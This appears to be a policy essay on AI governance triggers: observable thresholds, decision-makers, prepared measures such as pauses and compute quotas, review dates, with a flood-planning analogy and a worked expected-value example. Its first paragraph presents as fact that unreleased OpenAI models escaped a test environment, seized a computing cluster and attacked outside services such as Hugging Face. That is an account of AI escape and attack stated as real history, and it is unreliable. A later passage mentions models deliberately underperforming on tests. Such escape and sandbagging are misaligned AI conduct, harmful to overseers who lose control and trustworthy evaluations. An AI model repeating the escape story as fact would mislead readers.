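Nobody had to stage a demonstration to get these agreements. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as acting under pressure after such incidents. A real accident draws attention without risking a campaigner's credibility. Amazon's discovery is the closest thing to a demonstration of misuse, and it led to a dispute over whether the danger was real. Anthropic said other models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed.

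Nobody has tried extreme security, so Clark's fear about it is untested. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from keeping out foreign government hackers.

### Preparing a drastic measure without using it yet

The no-regret measures on Clark's lists do too little if AI comes soon, and the drastic ones cost too much if it doesn't. A government can partly address this problem with a *trigger*, an observable event, fixed in advance, that sets off a costly measure. The government pays for the preparation now, and for the measure itself only if the event happens.

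Triggers can also help people with different forecasts agree. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research, which broadly means controlling how fast it advances. IFP suggests treating this as an if-then rule. If automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk, companies would move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Erdil could support the rule because he thinks it probably won't take effect for years, and Kokotajlo could support it because he thinks it will take effect sooner. IFP names Clark among the industry leaders who have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development.

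A trigger needs an observable threshold, a named decision-maker, a measure that people have drafted and rehearsed, and a date for review.

### A threshold people can observe

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and colleagues, first circulated in November 2025) recommends that China require *frontier safety policies*, in which developers commit beforehand to specific safeguards for models that cross a dangerous capability threshold. Chinese law divides emergencies into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and these policies belong to the first two phases. The paper compares them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

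Two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, have published a framework with two thresholds for each danger. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra safeguards and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can stop its release or further development. The yellow line comes first, which gives people time to act and to check whether their tests work.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing AI development aggressively from around the Automated Coder milestone. That milestone is hard to use as a legal threshold because it depends on a company's hypothetical choice between its programmers and its AI, which an official can't observe.

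De Mooy finds a better model in export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key length at which its rules applied, so companies knew when they needed permission, but it kept its assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish the score on a hacking test at which an AI rule applies and keep the test questions classified.

### Someone with the authority to decide

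In 2026, parts of the US government treated Anthropic in incompatible ways. The Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test its models and then ordered it to cut off foreign users. A trigger works badly if three agencies each think another one is in charge, or if each thinks it can act alone. IFP therefore asks the White House to assign clear roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that a bipartisan bill has also raised the possibility of the government intervening to shut down dangerous AI systems.

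A decision-maker with wide discretion can also abuse it. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power applies equally to every company, while a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Unequal treatment is easier to spot when the rule is a numerical limit.

### A measure that is ready to use

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes four measures, which differ a lot in how much preparation they need.

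| Measure | What companies would have to do | Main preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their computing power to run existing models for customers | Very little |
| Computing quotas | Use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside companies and rules on what to publish |
| Age limit | Let only models that finished training at least about nine months ago help with AI research | Auditors who can recognise AI research |
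| Risk limit | Stay below a set risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Skilled and independent risk assessors |

The project would begin with the pause as a stopgap, then introduce either the quotas or the age limit, and finally the risk limit. It considers the risk limit the best of the four if assessors do their job well, because companies could continue whenever they had good evidence of safety. In the meantime, it recommends trying out the safety quota at 5–20%, and choosing auditors and settling their access in advance.

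The age limit becomes a greater burden when AI improves faster, so it partly serves as a trigger without anyone having to announce an emergency. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, the rate IFP cites. The newest model can then handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model can. If the length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, the ratio is about 4.8. Someone who expects slow progress can accept the rule knowing that it will be a small burden if they are right.

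Agreements between countries need much more preparation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries declare their computers and stop training new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes under rules that make all frontier AI research public. Each country also puts new data centres where its rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each would destroy its own computers if the deal collapsed. To enforce the first pause, inspectors need equipment that restricts a data centre to running existing models. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says parts of this work have begun but much remains to be done.

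A crisis may not leave time for long-term work on verification. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, while the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. It predicts that the moment when a president takes superintelligence seriously will be more like the missile crisis. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on verifying what frontier AI developers do, and the essay suggests that a crisis could multiply that number by 100 or more. It argues that the people already in the field should first prepare tools that officials could use and trust immediately, such as inspection procedures, satellite monitoring and records of where chips went. Elaborate tamper-proof hardware can wait until a temporary deal has provided more time and attracted funding.

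### A date for review

A plan prepared in advance can become outdated before it is used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, written before the political will for one existed. Its drafters think it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI would make it less effective. Somebody therefore has to check regularly whether the threshold and the measure still fit the technology.

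A review date also limits how long an emergency measure lasts. De Mooy worries that the secret American framework will become permanent without public debate. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year into an American pause, so officials would have to review the pause well before then.

The institute can use the same four parts on a small scale. It might agree that if METR finds AI has quadrupled the speed of research at any leading company, the director will have two weeks to move everyone in the training programme to testing models. The staff would practise the move once a year, and the board would review the threshold every June. Savings kept for a final warning could cover the extra cost.

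### What flood planners already do

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. It is large when a decision is hard to reverse and useful information is coming. A trigger resembles a financial option because preparing now makes a drastic measure available later, much as buying an option gives its holder the right to make a purchase later. Keeping a choice open often takes preparation, since a government that hasn't hired inspectors can't send them next month.

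Britain's Thames Estuary 2100 plan uses this idea to protect London from flooding. Planners didn't know how fast the sea would rise, so they mapped several sequences of works instead of choosing one. They track sea level and other indicators, review the plan regularly, and can bring works forward if the water rises faster than expected. Under the current schedule, they will choose by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences are ready by 2070. Researchers call this approach *adaptive planning under deep uncertainty*. Uncertainty is deep when experts can't agree on the probabilities.

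Planners can find the deadline for a decision by subtracting the lead time from the date the measure will be needed. For example, if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and a barrier takes 30 years to build, they must decide while the water is still 15 centimetres below the dangerous level.

The same calculation is possible for AI but much less reliable. If the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, as in Kokotajlo's simple model, a measure that takes a year to set up must be triggered in May 2027, when AI makes programmers about 4.6 times as fast in the model. If progress became twice as fast at that point, the government would have six months instead of twelve. Officials might not discover this until they were halfway through hiring inspectors, whereas flood planners have years to notice that the sea is rising faster.

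### How triggers fail

The evidence that a trigger has been met may be ambiguous. In August 2026, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its latest models had put AI on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. A trigger defined as "faster than the previous trend" would have gone off on Anthropic's figures but not on Epoch's. Naming the test in advance settles which figure counts, though that figure could still be wrong. Companies might also make their models underperform on purpose, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

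Agreement can come too late even if the evidence is good. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone accepts that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. An earlier threshold reduces this risk but causes more false alarms.

People can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Altman's pledge shrank within about two months, without any emergency to justify the change. Companies facing a risk limit would have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to persuade assessors that their models are safe. Honest revisions cause trouble too. When Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, he changed only a forecast, but the same change to a law could force companies to stop work years earlier. Allowing changes only at scheduled reviews gives companies less opportunity to lobby during a crisis, though it also keeps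 a bad threshold in place for longer.

Preparation makes a good response easier, but leaders may still ignore the plan. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* objected that Plan A assumes politicians will accept its view of superintelligence and China by 2028. The commenter thought a government might prefer to take over the AI companies.

*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues against waiting for a trigger because the danger is already large enough to act on. It cites Stuart Russell's advice that someone facing an uncertain deadline should do what would be best for the shortest one. If the institute applied that advice to every decision, it would spend all its savings this year. The advice is more convincing for a measure that prevents an irreversible disaster and costs little by comparison.

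### Acting now, waiting and preparing

Suppose a government is considering a pause on training more capable models. The pause does 60 units of good if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive within five years, and none if it wouldn't. Either way, it does 20 units of harm through lost growth and political support.

The government can pause now and pay the 20 units whatever happens. It can wait and improvise, which produces a pause in time in only one of every five cases where the danger comes, and costs nothing in the others. Or it can spend 2 units on preparing a pause with a trigger. The trigger misses the danger 30% of the time. If there is no danger, it still has a 10% chance of causing a needless pause. If *p* is the chance of dangerous AI within five years, the expected value of the trigger is

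*p* × 0.7 × (60 − 20) − (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 20 − 2

| Chance of dangerous AI within five years | Pause now | Wait and improvise | Prepare with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| 80% | 28 | 6.4 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, the trigger is the best choice if the chance of danger is between 18% and 53%. Below that range the preparation isn't worthwhile, and above it the government should pause now. The trigger also has to be more reliable when danger is more likely. If the chance of danger is 50%, the trigger is the best choice only if it misses fewer than 35% of dangers, and if the chance is 80%, it can miss no more than 5%.

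The size of the disaster matters even more. If a timely pause did 600 units of good instead of 60, pausing now would be best whenever the chance of danger was above about 8%. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction can reject the trigger without expecting AI especially soon, because a 30% chance of missing that danger is too high.

That conclusion assumes a pause started now would still be in force when the danger arrived, which is doubtful if only the United States pauses. If it ended too soon in half the dangerous cases, its benefit would fall from 600 units to an average of 300, and the trigger would be better than pausing now at every probability. The case for pausing immediately is therefore much stronger for an international agreement that could last decades than for a national pause that China could outlast.

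Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about aggressive pacing today. Some think it would clearly do good on average, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. They all support starting a moderate pilot now. In the example, suppose a pilot gives up 1 unit of good and reduces the trigger's miss rate from 30% to 20%. The pilot is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 25% if a timely pause does 60 units of good, or above 2% if it does 600.
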